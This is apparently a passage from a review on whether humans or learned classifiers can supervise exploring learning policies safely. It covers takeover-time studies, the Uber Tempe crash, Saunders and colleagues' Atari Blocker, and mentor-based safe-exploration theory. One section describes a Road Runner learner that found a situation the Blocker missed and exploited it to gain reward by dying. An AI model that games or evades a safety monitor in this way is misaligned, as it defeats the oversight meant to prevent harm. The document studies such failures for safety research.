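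One failure may not be enough to correct a driver's expectations. Halfway through the second Volvo experiment, the car drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. A driver may have concluded from the drift that the car could recover on its own. In Russell and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, people kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel more after the surprise event. An exploring policy that often wanders and then corrects itself could, like the Volvo, mislead its supervisor into expecting it to recover on its own.

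Low trust in a policy doesn't prove that a supervisor can foresee what it will do. Zero crashes among 26 drivers is compatible with a true crash rate of about 11 per cent, which is far too high for anyone guarding a dangerous machine. Those drivers could also see the obstacle, so they only had to recognise that the car might not avoid it. A sudden steering command on a clear road gives no sign until the car begins to turn, so a supervisor who distrusts the policy may be ready to act without knowing which way the car will go.

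The 26 professionals Chu and colleagues interviewed had received weeks or months of training, and one said that about half his group had failed the exams. Of the 26, 24 said they paid much more attention when supervising than when driving themselves. In risky situations, 21 preferred to take control even if the car's decision might be right, the opposite of the mistake the Volvo drivers made. These are self-reports, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that some drivers may not have wanted to admit lapses at work. The interviews also don't measure how often drivers predict the car correctly.

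Drivers seem to learn more from experience than from instruction. One driver's company had told him that the car's radar often missed low objects, but he found it hard to use that knowledge when an obstacle suddenly appeared. Being startled once taught him to handle it better the next time. This fits the Volvo result that classroom training prevented few crashes. With an exploring policy, however, the supervisor may learn from one mistake only for the next version of the policy to make a different one instead.

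Safety drivers also sometimes wait before taking over. One said his company wanted drivers to take over less readily so that engineers could see how the car's odd behaviour developed. Another occasionally let the car behave strangely on an empty road out of curiosity. *MILE* mentions people who wait for a robot to fail in a recoverable way before they take control. Waiting gives the policy more to learn from, but it is safe only if the supervisor can foresee which failures will stay recoverable.

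AVSC (2019), an industry consortium on automated-vehicle safety, recommends periodic re-evaluation and training for test drivers. Drivers told Chu and colleagues that their companies paid less attention to this once the drivers were no longer novices. If a policy learns on the road, even a monthly check would mostly test the driver's knowledge of versions that no longer exist.

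## Whether a supervisor can react in time and correctly

A supervisor who doesn't foresee an error can still correct it if the error becomes visible early enough. Most research on this question concerns ordinary drivers who take over from a self-driving car. Researchers measure the drivers' takeover time, which is the time from a critical event or a warning to the driver's first control action.

### How long drivers take

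*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments' 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions, had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the slowest group had a 60-second countdown and little reason to hurry.

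The time available was one of the strongest influences on how quickly drivers took over. In experiments that compared a long time limit with a short one, drivers with the long limit took 1.35 seconds more on average, perhaps because they checked their mirrors or adjusted their position first. Holding a device such as a phone added 1.33 seconds, and other traffic added about half a second. Age made no clear difference, but drivers were one second faster on their second takeover than on their first.

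These figures don't transfer directly to safety drivers. Most participants were free to do something else, while a safety driver watches the road and often keeps both hands near the wheel, which should make takeovers faster. But most participants received a warning, and a safety driver may get none. The averages are probably too low, because they leave out participants who never reacted.

### Takeovers without a warning

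An exploring policy usually gives no warning of a dangerous action. When researchers tested drivers with and without a takeover request in the same experiment, drivers took 0.58 seconds longer to respond without one. Across all experiments, only 34 of the 520 average response times came from experiments without a request. Their mean was shorter, at 2.40 seconds compared with 2.75 for the rest, probably because drivers in those experiments were more often supposed to be watching the road.

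Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that separates the main influences. For an urgent event with no warning and a driver who is only supervising the car, it gives about 1.8 seconds, or about 2.2 seconds if the driver also has to take other road users into account.

Records from real cars suggest that faster takeovers are possible. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculate an average takeover time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that Favarò and colleagues collected from four manufacturers. The manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so their drivers or measurement methods must have differed a lot.

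One to two seconds is therefore a fair estimate of an attentive safety driver's average response time, but an average doesn't show the slow responses that cause crashes. Liang and colleagues find that takeover times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses. In the experiments they list as examples, the standard deviation is mostly between 30 and 60 per cent of the mean. If a supervisor's response times follow a log-normal distribution (a typical skewed distribution) with a mean of 1.8 seconds and a standard deviation of 45 per cent of the mean, one response in 20 takes longer than 3.3 seconds, and one in 100 takes longer than about 4.5 seconds.

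The first control action also doesn't end the danger. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance, and examined 6,206 in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing on the one ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the takeover than it had in the five seconds before. Among takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off.

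The lag arises because a driver who has just touched the brake may not yet be slowing the car enough to make the time to collision rise. If a car is 20 metres behind another and closing at 5 metres per second, the time to collision is four seconds. It starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the car in front exceeds the closing speed squared divided by the gap, which here is 1.25 metres per second squared.

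Wang and Zhou couldn't measure how long drivers took to notice the danger, because there was usually no warning to time them from. Their data also contain only takeovers, so they leave out any driver who never reacted. Because the results cover only what happens after a driver acts, they suggest that a supervisor needs more time than the takeover time alone.

### How much time a steering error leaves

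Suppose a car 1.8 metres wide is driving along the middle of a lane 3.6 metres wide, with 0.9 metres to spare on each side. A bad command leaves it pointing 3 degrees away from the direction of the lane. At speed *v* it drifts sideways at *v* × sin 3°, about 5 per cent of its forward speed, and crosses the edge of the lane after

*t* = 0.9 / (*v* × sin 3°)

That takes about six seconds at 10 km/h but only about 0.6 seconds at 100 km/h, which is less than the fastest average in the 129 experiments.

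The driver must also start correcting before the car reaches the edge, because a car can't change direction instantly. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, using a simulator and 20 staff and students of the University of Leeds. A simulated car drove itself round a bend at 29 km/h while the participant watched with hands resting loosely on the wheel. During each 15-second trial, the computer added a constant error to the car's rate of turn without alerting the participant. Without a takeover, the car would have crossed the edge of the road between 2.2 and 19.5 seconds later, depending on the size of the error. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

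They always took over before the car reached the edge, and the car still left the road in only 0.25 per cent of trials. On average, and without any other task, the time remaining at takeover followed a simple rule:

time remaining = 0.33 s + 0.36 × time available when the fault began

For each extra second a fault allowed, participants thus took about 0.64 seconds longer to react. With the most severe fault, they reacted in about 1.1 seconds and had about 1.1 seconds left afterward. If the fault allowed five seconds, they took about 2.9 seconds to react. A slower drift leaves a larger margin, but much of the extra time passes before the driver acts.

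Mole and colleagues treat half a second before the car would reach the road edge as a rough point of no return, because the driver who came closest to the edge without leaving the road took control with 0.46 seconds left. The table applies that half-second to the car with the 3-degree error. It is only a guide, since the true limit depends on the car and its speed.

| Speed | Time until the car crosses the lane edge | Time for the supervisor to notice and begin steering |
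|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 6.2 s | 5.7 s |
| 30 km/h | 2.1 s | 1.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 0.6 s | 0.1 s |

A typical attentive supervisor would react in time at 10 km/h and often at 30 km/h, but would usually react too late at 50 km/h. At 100 km/h, nobody could react in time unless they had already seen the car begin to turn.

The Leeds results are close to a best case. Each participant did 192 trials, and every trial that involved watching the car contained a fault, so they knew something would go wrong within seconds. There was no traffic and little to distract them. Mole and colleagues predict from the data that a fault that leaves the driver two seconds to react would take the car off the road about 1.3 per cent of the time. The predicted rate rises to 4.4 per cent if the driver is also listening for target letters in a stream of spoken letters.

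They then consider drivers who react one second slower, roughly the extra delay other research finds when people face a takeover they have not experienced before. If the car stopped turning in a bend and went straight on, more than 75 per cent of failures would end with it out of its lane, both on a rural road at 60 miles per hour and on a motorway at 70.

Hiring people with fast reactions would not easily solve this. In the Leeds model, 61 per cent of the variation is between responses by the same person, and only about 35 per cent is between people. These shares are approximate because there were just 20 participants, but they suggest that even a fast supervisor will sometimes react slowly.

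### How delay shrinks the safe set

The same delay limits how close a car can safely come to an obstacle. A delay of τ seconds adds *v*τ metres to the braking distance, so with braking *a* and a margin *m* the car needs

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/2*a* + *m*

The car in the earlier braking example travels at 15 metres per second (54 km/h), brakes at 6 metres per second squared and must stop 2 metres short. For this car, the last two terms come to about 21 metres, and every second of delay adds another 15 metres.

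| Delay | Basis for the figure | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | An ideal automatic filter | 21 m |
| 1.14 s | The manufacturers' records | 38 m |
| 1.5 s | A round figure for an attentive supervisor | 43 m |
| 1.8 s | The model by Zhang and colleagues, for an urgent event without a warning | 48 m |
| 3.3 s | The slowest one in 20 in the log-normal example | 70 m |

With a delay of 1.5 seconds, the human's safe set begins about 43 metres from the obstacle, more than twice as far away as the filter's. If a supervisor waited until 21 metres to react, the car would hit the obstacle at full speed, because it would travel 22.5 metres before the brakes came on.

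Between 43 and 21 metres, the supervisor has to choose whether to take over or wait. A policy that brakes fairly firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, can wait until it is 30 metres away and still stop in time, so at 43 metres it looks exactly like a policy that isn't going to brake at all. If the supervisor takes over there, the policy gets no data on whether its own braking would have worked. If the supervisor waits and the policy doesn't brake, it is too late to prevent the crash.

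A supervisor can avoid the dilemma by keeping the car slow, but this limits what the policy can try. At 21 metres from the obstacle, an ideal filter would allow 54 km/h, while a supervisor with a 1.5-second delay could allow only about 31 km/h. At 10 km/h the strip almost disappears, because the car needs about 7 metres with the delay and just under 3 without it. But a policy trained only at 10 km/h learns little about driving at 50 km/h.

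Drivers who must take back control of an ordinary automated car need far more distance than this. Liang and colleagues compared the time limits that researchers recommend with observed takeover times. The recommended limits left 2.65 seconds for the takeover and an average of six seconds after it. At 15 metres per second, a car travels about 130 metres in that time. Those limits allow for distracted drivers and a comfortable transition, so they are too generous for a safety driver. But they show how much time researchers want drivers to have to steady the car after first touching the controls.

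### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, had one operator behind the wheel. Its software was still under development, though it was not exploring by trial and error. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, used data from the car's sensors and cameras to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

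| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detects her by radar at about 71 km/h and labels her a vehicle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 s | Switches the label between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 s | Labels her a bicycle, still not in the car's path | Looking down |
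| 1.5 s | Labels her "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second pause begins | Looking down |
| About 1 s | Pause continues | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Disengages, at 63 km/h | Turns the wheel |
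| 0.7 s after impact | Disengaged | Brakes |

The system detected the woman early but never predicted her path correctly. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the software changed its label for her, it discarded the record of her earlier positions and treated her as a new object.

Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that didn't exist. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It didn't alert the operator when the pause began. Uber had also limited how quickly the software could increase braking. At that limit, the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their maximum permitted force, but only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. If the permitted braking couldn't prevent a collision, the software wouldn't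 brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Uber's design thus relied on a person to handle the emergency. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for any supervisor to use, since even the fastest group in the 129 experiments took an average of 0.69 seconds to react. The operator had to see the danger without help, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The car was about 107 metres from the woman when its radar first detected her, and nothing blocked the operator's view of her. In a test under the same street lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in similar clothes from 194 metres away.

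These measurements allow a rough estimate of when braking had to begin. Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity. From just under 70 km/h, it needed about 21 metres to stop, so full braking had to begin at least 1.1 seconds before impact. The operator looked up about one second before impact, when even instant full braking would probably not quite have stopped the car in time, although it would have made the impact much slower. An operator who was watching when the woman first came within radar range could have taken three seconds to react and still stopped.

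The operator told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction at that time. Records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the console. In the almost three minutes before the crash, she looked there 23 times.

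The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Some months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The company filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings.

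Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and relied on a human supervisor instead. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the true result might have been worse.

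Supporters of human supervision can fairly reply that the operator broke company rules and that an attentive driver would have coped. The crash is mainly evidence about whether supervisors pay attention, and only weak evidence about how fast they react when they do. But it also shows that a human can do little when the software hands over an emergency in its last second.

### Fast but wrong

Uber's records also include a different kind of failure, in which the operator reacted in time but still crashed. According to the NTSB, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. With another second, the operator might have seen the parked car too, or chosen to brake.

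Short deadlines seem to make such mistakes more likely. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard, and they warn that a short takeover time can be a sign of danger. Liang and colleagues also report that tight time limits lead to overreaction.

The Leeds experiment measured how steering depends on the time left. When participants had no other task, the largest turn of the steering wheel just after takeover was roughly

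36° × *T*^(−0.85)

where *T* is the number of seconds before the car would have crossed the edge. With one second left, drivers turned the wheel about 36 degrees. With half a second left, they turned it about 64 degrees. Much of this increase is appropriate, because a car closer to the edge needs a sharper correction. The danger grows with speed. For the same turn of the wheel, a car's sideways acceleration rises roughly with the square of its speed, so a movement that is harmless at the simulator's 29 km/h can produce about 12 times as much at 100 km/h, if the tyres grip at all. Drivers normally steer more gently at higher speeds, but the experiment did not test whether they still do so when startled.

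Drivers can also correct too little. When participants in Leeds had to listen for spoken letters, they took over slightly later and, with the same time remaining, turned the wheel about 12 per cent less. A safety driver talking to an engineer in the passenger seat might make the same mistake, although the experiment did not test conversation.

### Errors that no late action can repair

Sometimes even a perfect response comes too late. A car whose tyres allow 8 metres per second squared of acceleration in any direction can follow a bend with a 50-metre radius at up to √(8 × 50) = 20 metres per second (72 km/h). If an exploring policy enters the bend at 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the car will run wide whatever the supervisor does, because braking and steering share the same grip and braking leaves less for turning.

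The supervisor has to slow the car before the bend, which takes about 14 metres at full braking. A 1.5-second delay adds 37.5 metres. The supervisor must therefore start to react about 52 metres before the bend, while the car is still on a straight road and centred in its lane. At that point the only sign of trouble is the car's speed, and the policy might still brake by itself.

A crash caused by entering a bend too fast isn't locally avoidable, so the supervisor has to know the safe speed in advance. A speed limit for each stretch of road would prevent the crash more reliably, if someone has mapped the bend and knows how much grip there is.

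### A stop button that works

Even a correct and timely decision is useless if the car doesn't carry it out. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *Other Autonomous Vehicle Safety Argument Observations*, warn about test cars in which the computer that drives the car also reads the big red stop button. If that computer fails but keeps sending commands, pressing the button may have no effect. They call this a single point of failure and want an independent mechanism that can make the car safe without the driving computer.

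Such a button still works when an exploring policy issues a bad command, because the computer is still working. The dangerous case is a fault that both produces a bad command and blocks the button. More switches don't help if they all depend on the same computer. Operators of the Tempe car could disengage its driving system by braking, steering, accelerating, pressing a red knob or unfastening their seat belt. Whether these controls protect against such a fault depends on how each one is built, for example whether it has a separate circuit that can cut off the computer's commands. Engineers could test this on a closed track by freezing the driving computer while it is steering and then using each control in turn.

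A car halfway round a bend still needs steering after the computer is cut off, so the supervisor must have working steering and brakes immediately. The handover should also be quick. Wang and Zhou found that in about two thirds of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver had begun to act while the assistance was still on. The typical gap was only 0.08 seconds, but a car at 100 km/h travels more than two metres in that time. If the disengagement logic is slower, the supervisor may be working against the policy's steering during the most important moments.

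### What training can improve

Practice makes takeovers faster. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers were one second faster on their second takeover, a large gain compared with the average of 2.72 seconds. Drivers who could anticipate the request were about half a second faster. The researchers recommend prioritizing driver preparation and training over new kinds of warning. The 1.14-second average from the manufacturers' records fits this advice, but it is weak evidence for training because those takeovers also happened in real cars, unlike those in most of the experiments.

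In the Leeds model, losing the same second raises the chance of leaving the lane on the rural and motorway bends from a few per cent to more than 75 per cent. It therefore matters that a safety driver gets less practice as the policy improves, which is also when the engineers are likely to raise the speed.

Most of this evidence comes from people who repeated the same kind of takeover, and none of these studies measures how much practice with one fault helps with another. Training in basic car control, such as emergency braking and recovering from a sudden swerve, is more likely to carry over to new faults than rehearsing particular scenarios.

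Uber's training was more practical than the classroom instruction in Victor and colleagues' Volvo experiments. The course lasted at least three weeks and included staged emergencies on a closed track, with motorised dummies as pedestrians stepping into the road away from a crosswalk. Operators had to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. The operator in Tempe had completed her training and driven the same route 73 times with the software in control. She and other operators told investigators that they regularly encountered people crossing in the middle of the road.

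## Whether a human can watch for as long as learning takes

A supervisor has to keep reacting in time until the policy stops making dangerous mistakes. Kendall and colleagues trained the policy on their Twizy in a quarter of an hour. A program that learns an Atari game from the screen needs millions of frames, far more than anyone can check. Saunders and colleagues tested a compromise in 2017, in which a person watches only the start of training and a second program then takes over the supervision.

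### Four and a half hours of Atari

Two of the researchers acted as supervisors. The work had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, a person watched a new learner play a slowed-down game, blocked catastrophic actions and substituted safe ones. The learner received a penalty for each blocked action. The computer stored every situation and proposed action, along with whether the person had blocked it.
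2. The researchers paused the game and used these records to train a classifier, which they called the Blocker. It is a neural network that imitates the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker replaced the person, and the learner trained for another 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

The Blocker gives each action a score and blocks those above a threshold. A low threshold catches more dangerous actions but also stops many harmless ones. The researchers suggest starting with a very low threshold and raising it only until the learner can make progress.

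Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so the researchers defined one for each game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What replaced a blocked action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moving up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | The same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on the first level | Another choice by the learner | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

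Learners without oversight had more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner they died at a rate of 0.005 per frame. The scheme cut that rate by a factor of 50, to about 100 deaths per million frames, which would still be unacceptable for a real machine.

In further tests on Pong, the same Blocker stopped every catastrophe when the researchers applied it to learners with other network designs and another learning algorithm. It also stopped a learner they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden strip. A few hours of human work can therefore protect many learners, whereas a safety driver has to start again with each new car.

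The person can label only what the learner tries. In Space Invaders, the learner starts on the left. After the person blocked its shots at the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely went near the other two. The researchers estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to collect enough examples. They avoided this by starting some games in the middle or on the right. Changing the starting position is easy in a game, but choosing where to start requires knowing which dangers are missing from the data.

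### How the Road Runner learner got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Learning programs often discover that dying at the right moment makes them repeat part of the first level, where they can earn more points than on the harder second level. The Blocker was supposed to prevent this.

With the first version, the death rate was very low early in training, but after 16 million frames it rose almost to that of a learner without oversight. The learner had started moving along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it stayed until the coyote killed it. This position looked different from the others, and the Blocker presumably failed to detect the danger.

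The learner needed no information about the Blocker to find its mistakes by trial and error. It tried many actions, and those that led to a profitable death without being blocked earned more reward, so it repeated them. A classifier that misses one dangerous situation in a thousand may therefore fail much more often than that if the learner finds that situation and keeps returning to it.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the Blocker and found mistakes in the human labels. After they spent 20 minutes correcting the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. The supervisors' errors had mattered, even though the game was slowed down and the danger was easy to avoid. These errors could be corrected afterward, which is not possible for a safety driver.

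### Why the watch cannot end

Saunders and colleagues tested whether the Blocker is still needed once the learner has learned to avoid catastrophes. They trained another learner that a person guarded only at first. After the person left, the learner still received a large penalty for each catastrophe, but nothing blocked it. In Pong, the penalty was larger than anything the learner could gain by entering the forbidden strip. The learner mostly avoided the strip but never stopped entering it.

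The cause was catastrophic forgetting, in which training on other data makes a neural network lose something it learned earlier. Saunders and colleagues describe the cycle in a short 2018 version of the paper. Once a learner avoids an action, its new experience contains no examples of that action's bad result. Further training gradually overwrites what it learned about the action, until it tries the action again.

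To check this explanation, the researchers measured how often the guarded Pong learner *attempted* a catastrophe after it had mastered the game. They varied whether it was still learning and whether it chose actions partly at random.

| Still learning? | How it chose actions | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Partly at random | 0.012 |
| Yes | Always the top-rated action | 0.079 |
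| No | Partly at random | 0.003 |
| No | Always the top-rated action | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't stop the learner from attempting catastrophic actions until the researchers also turned learning off. During training, its probability of choosing such an action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3, long after it had mastered the game.

The safety filter must therefore stay in place for as long as the policy learns, and longer if the finished policy still acts partly at random. A program is better suited to this than a person, because a fixed Blocker doesn't learn and so can't forget. People's attention starts to fade within the first half hour of watching, and dangerous actions are rare. The trained learner attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, which is about once in 22 hours at the 0.8 seconds per frame that the human supervisor needed.

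### What a training set costs

Saunders and colleagues give a simple formula for the time a person must spend watching before a classifier can take over:

*C* = *t* × ρ × *N*

Here *t* is the time the person needs for each observation, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe the learner attempts, and *N* is the number of attempted catastrophes that the classifier needs as examples. For Pong, this gives

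0.8 seconds × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours

The cost was low because the new learner kept heading for the forbidden strip. The person saw an attempt about every two minutes. After about 200,000 frames the learner had mostly stopped, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the researchers had begun with a learner that already behaved this well, the cost would have been

0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days

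Teaching a classifier that a paddle should stay away from the bottom of the screen would take a person 110 days of labelling without a break, or 333 eight-hour shifts. The researchers consider 0.1 seconds per observation the fastest a human can label, and even at that speed the job would take two weeks.

Training a policy in a simulator first, as Wang and colleagues did with their drone, makes it safer for the people around it, but collecting the examples a classifier needs then takes longer. Saunders and colleagues suggest using learners that seek out catastrophes early, which would lower ρ. In a paused game this adds no danger, because the person can block each attempt before it takes effect. On a road, a safety driver would have to catch more dangerous commands per hour.

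Some dangers also appear only late in training. The catastrophes in all three games could happen from the start, but in Montezuma's Revenge, another Atari game, the player can fall off ledges in many different rooms. The learning programs of 2017 might have needed 100 million frames to reach all those rooms. At 0.1 seconds per frame, a person working eight hours a day would need almost a year to watch that many.

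The scheme still takes much less work than watching everything. For Space Invaders, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames took four hours, and estimate that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. At that labelling rate it would have taken 500 hours, unless each labelled frame stood for four frames of play.

### How much a clean record proves

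Even a perfect record on 120 dangerous actions is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose a supervisor, human or automatic, misses each dangerous action independently with probability *p*. The chance of catching all 120 is (1 − *p*)¹²⁰. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 0.025

The supervisor could thus miss one dangerous action in 40 and still have a 5 per cent chance of a perfect score. At that miss rate, the chance of catching all of the next 100 dangerous actions would be about 8 per cent.

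When the number of dangerous actions caught without a miss is large, the upper bound on the miss rate is roughly three divided by that number. Showing that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent would therefore take about 3,000 consecutive catches. A person would need 111 hours to see that many dangerous actions at the early Pong learner's rate, and more than seven and a half years at the trained learner's rate.

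The same calculation applies to Templeton's comparison between test cars and ordinary drivers. On his figures, the supervisor of the Google car could miss one mistake in 25, so about 75 catches without a miss would show that they met this standard. The supervisor of the Uber car could miss only one in about 154,000 and would need around 460,000 catches. Both tests would take about six million miles of driving, three times the average distance between injury accidents. The distances match because a better car can have a less reliable supervisor, but it also makes fewer mistakes per mile, so each catch takes longer to collect.

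The calculation assumes that the dangerous actions are independent and resemble those still to come. The 120 examples in Pong don't meet this condition for the Blocker because it trained on them, so testing it would require new ones. The Road Runner learner broke the assumption more seriously, since it kept returning to a situation that the Blocker had missed. The early record is then a poor guide to later performance, however many catches it contains.

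### Looking ahead before blocking

Giving the learner a model that predicts the results of its actions can reduce how much a human has to watch. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) combined such a model with human intervention.

*Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that trains several classifiers to imitate a person's blocking decisions. Before taking an action, the system uses a model to simulate what would follow and the classifiers to check whether the simulated path is safe. If the path leads to a catastrophe, the system blocks the action and uses the model to plan a safer one.

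This resembles model predictive shielding, except that the classifiers learn what counts as a catastrophe from human decisions. Nobody has to define the failure set, but the system lacks shielding's formal guarantee.

Looking ahead helps most with catastrophes that aren't locally avoidable. Saunders and colleagues' Blocker uses only the current situation and action, so it would have to learn that a harmless-looking move leads to catastrophe much later. With a model, the classifiers only need to recognise the catastrophe when it appears in the simulation. Xu and colleagues report that their system can avoid both delayed and locally avoidable catastrophes. In their tests, it learned from less experience and had fewer catastrophes than the methods they compared it with.

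The system still needs a person to watch, because its classifiers learn by imitating that person's decisions. Longer forecasts also depend more on the model. If each simulated step had a one-in-a-thousand chance of going badly wrong, a forecast of 300 steps would fail about a quarter of the time.

### Learners that ask for help

A person could also rest while the learner is in familiar situations and return when it reaches a new one. Saunders and colleagues proposed this in 2017, but with a condition. For every new kind of catastrophe, the program that decides when to call the person must either block the action or make sure the person is watching.

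Plaut and colleagues developed a mathematical version in 2024. At each step, the learner either acts alone or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner never observes how dangerous an action was and learns only from the mentor's answers. Over a run of *T* steps, Plaut and colleagues compare the learner's chance of avoiding every catastrophe with the mentor's. They want both this difference and the share of steps on which the learner asks for help to approach zero as *T* grows.

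They first prove that this is impossible in general. Suppose situations lie on a line divided into 10,000 sections, and a coin toss has decided which of two actions is safe in each section. The wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000. The mentor knows the safe action in every section and is never in danger. A learner that asks the mentor for help 1,000 times in a million steps has no information about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it has to guess there, and about half its guesses are wrong. It takes roughly 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of surviving them all is about one in 77,000.

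A guarantee therefore needs further assumptions, and Plaut and colleagues make three main ones:

- **Advice carries over to similar situations.** If the learner uses the mentor's action from one situation in another, the added risk is at most *L* times the distance between them, where *L* is a fixed number. Plaut and colleagues call this local generalization.
- **The mentor is learnable.** The mentor follows one fixed policy from a known family, and that family is simple enough to learn when mistakes do no lasting harm.
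- **The learner can measure unfamiliarity.** It can calculate exactly how far the current situation is from the relevant earlier ones.

The algorithm predicts what the mentor would do. It then finds the nearest earlier situation in which the mentor gave that answer when asked about something unfamiliar. If the distance to that situation is above a threshold, the algorithm asks for help. Otherwise it usually acts on its prediction, but it sometimes asks at random to improve its predictions.

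The agent makes a limited number of mistakes because the mentor is learnable, and each mistake adds little risk because the situation is close to a familiar one. In the 2025 version by Plaut and colleagues, when a single number describes each situation, the threshold for a million-step run is 0.001 and the agent makes about 32 mistakes. With *L* = 1, the total added risk is about 0.03. These figures leave out constant factors and a logarithm, so they illustrate how the proof works rather than what a real system would achieve.

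The 2025 paper also extends the guarantee from safety to reward. The learner's average reward per step approaches what the mentor would earn from the same starting point, even if some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the system. Earlier guarantees of this kind applied only when the number of situations was finite, so a learner with enough time could ask the mentor about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many, which is closer to driving, where no two camera images are alike.

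The drawback is the number of questions. If *n* numbers describe a situation, the bound on the share of steps with a question shrinks only as *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2). The table illustrates this, again without constant factors.

| Numbers describing the situation | Share of steps with a question in a run of a million steps | Length of run at which the share falls to 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|
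| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 3 | 18% | 10¹⁶ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |

A policy that issues ten commands a second would reach 10⁸ steps in about four months, but would need over 30 million years to reach 10¹⁶. These are upper bounds, and a real learner might ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues suggest that starting with recorded data could considerably reduce the number of questions. They say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still an unsolved problem.

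The guarantee also depends on how good the mentor is, because a learner that matches a careless mentor will be careless too. In the theorem, the mentor answers before anything else happens, but a driver called on in an unfamiliar situation at speed needs a second or two just to begin steering. Saunders and colleagues point out that in some settings the program can block a suspicious action and let a person review it later, but this wouldn't work in moving traffic.

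### Making the unfamiliar look expensive

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an approach that doesn't need a measure of distance between situations. The agent considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives more weight to simpler ones. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it is built to treat a large loss, −*L*, as possible too. (This *L* is unrelated to the one in Plaut and colleagues' work.) After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. When its expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over.

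The mentor has an easier task than the supervisor in Saunders and colleagues' scheme, because the mentor must know one safe action in each situation but doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, if *L* is large enough, the agent acting on its own will never be the first to cause an event that a short program can describe, so if mentors never cause a catastrophe of this kind, neither does the agent.

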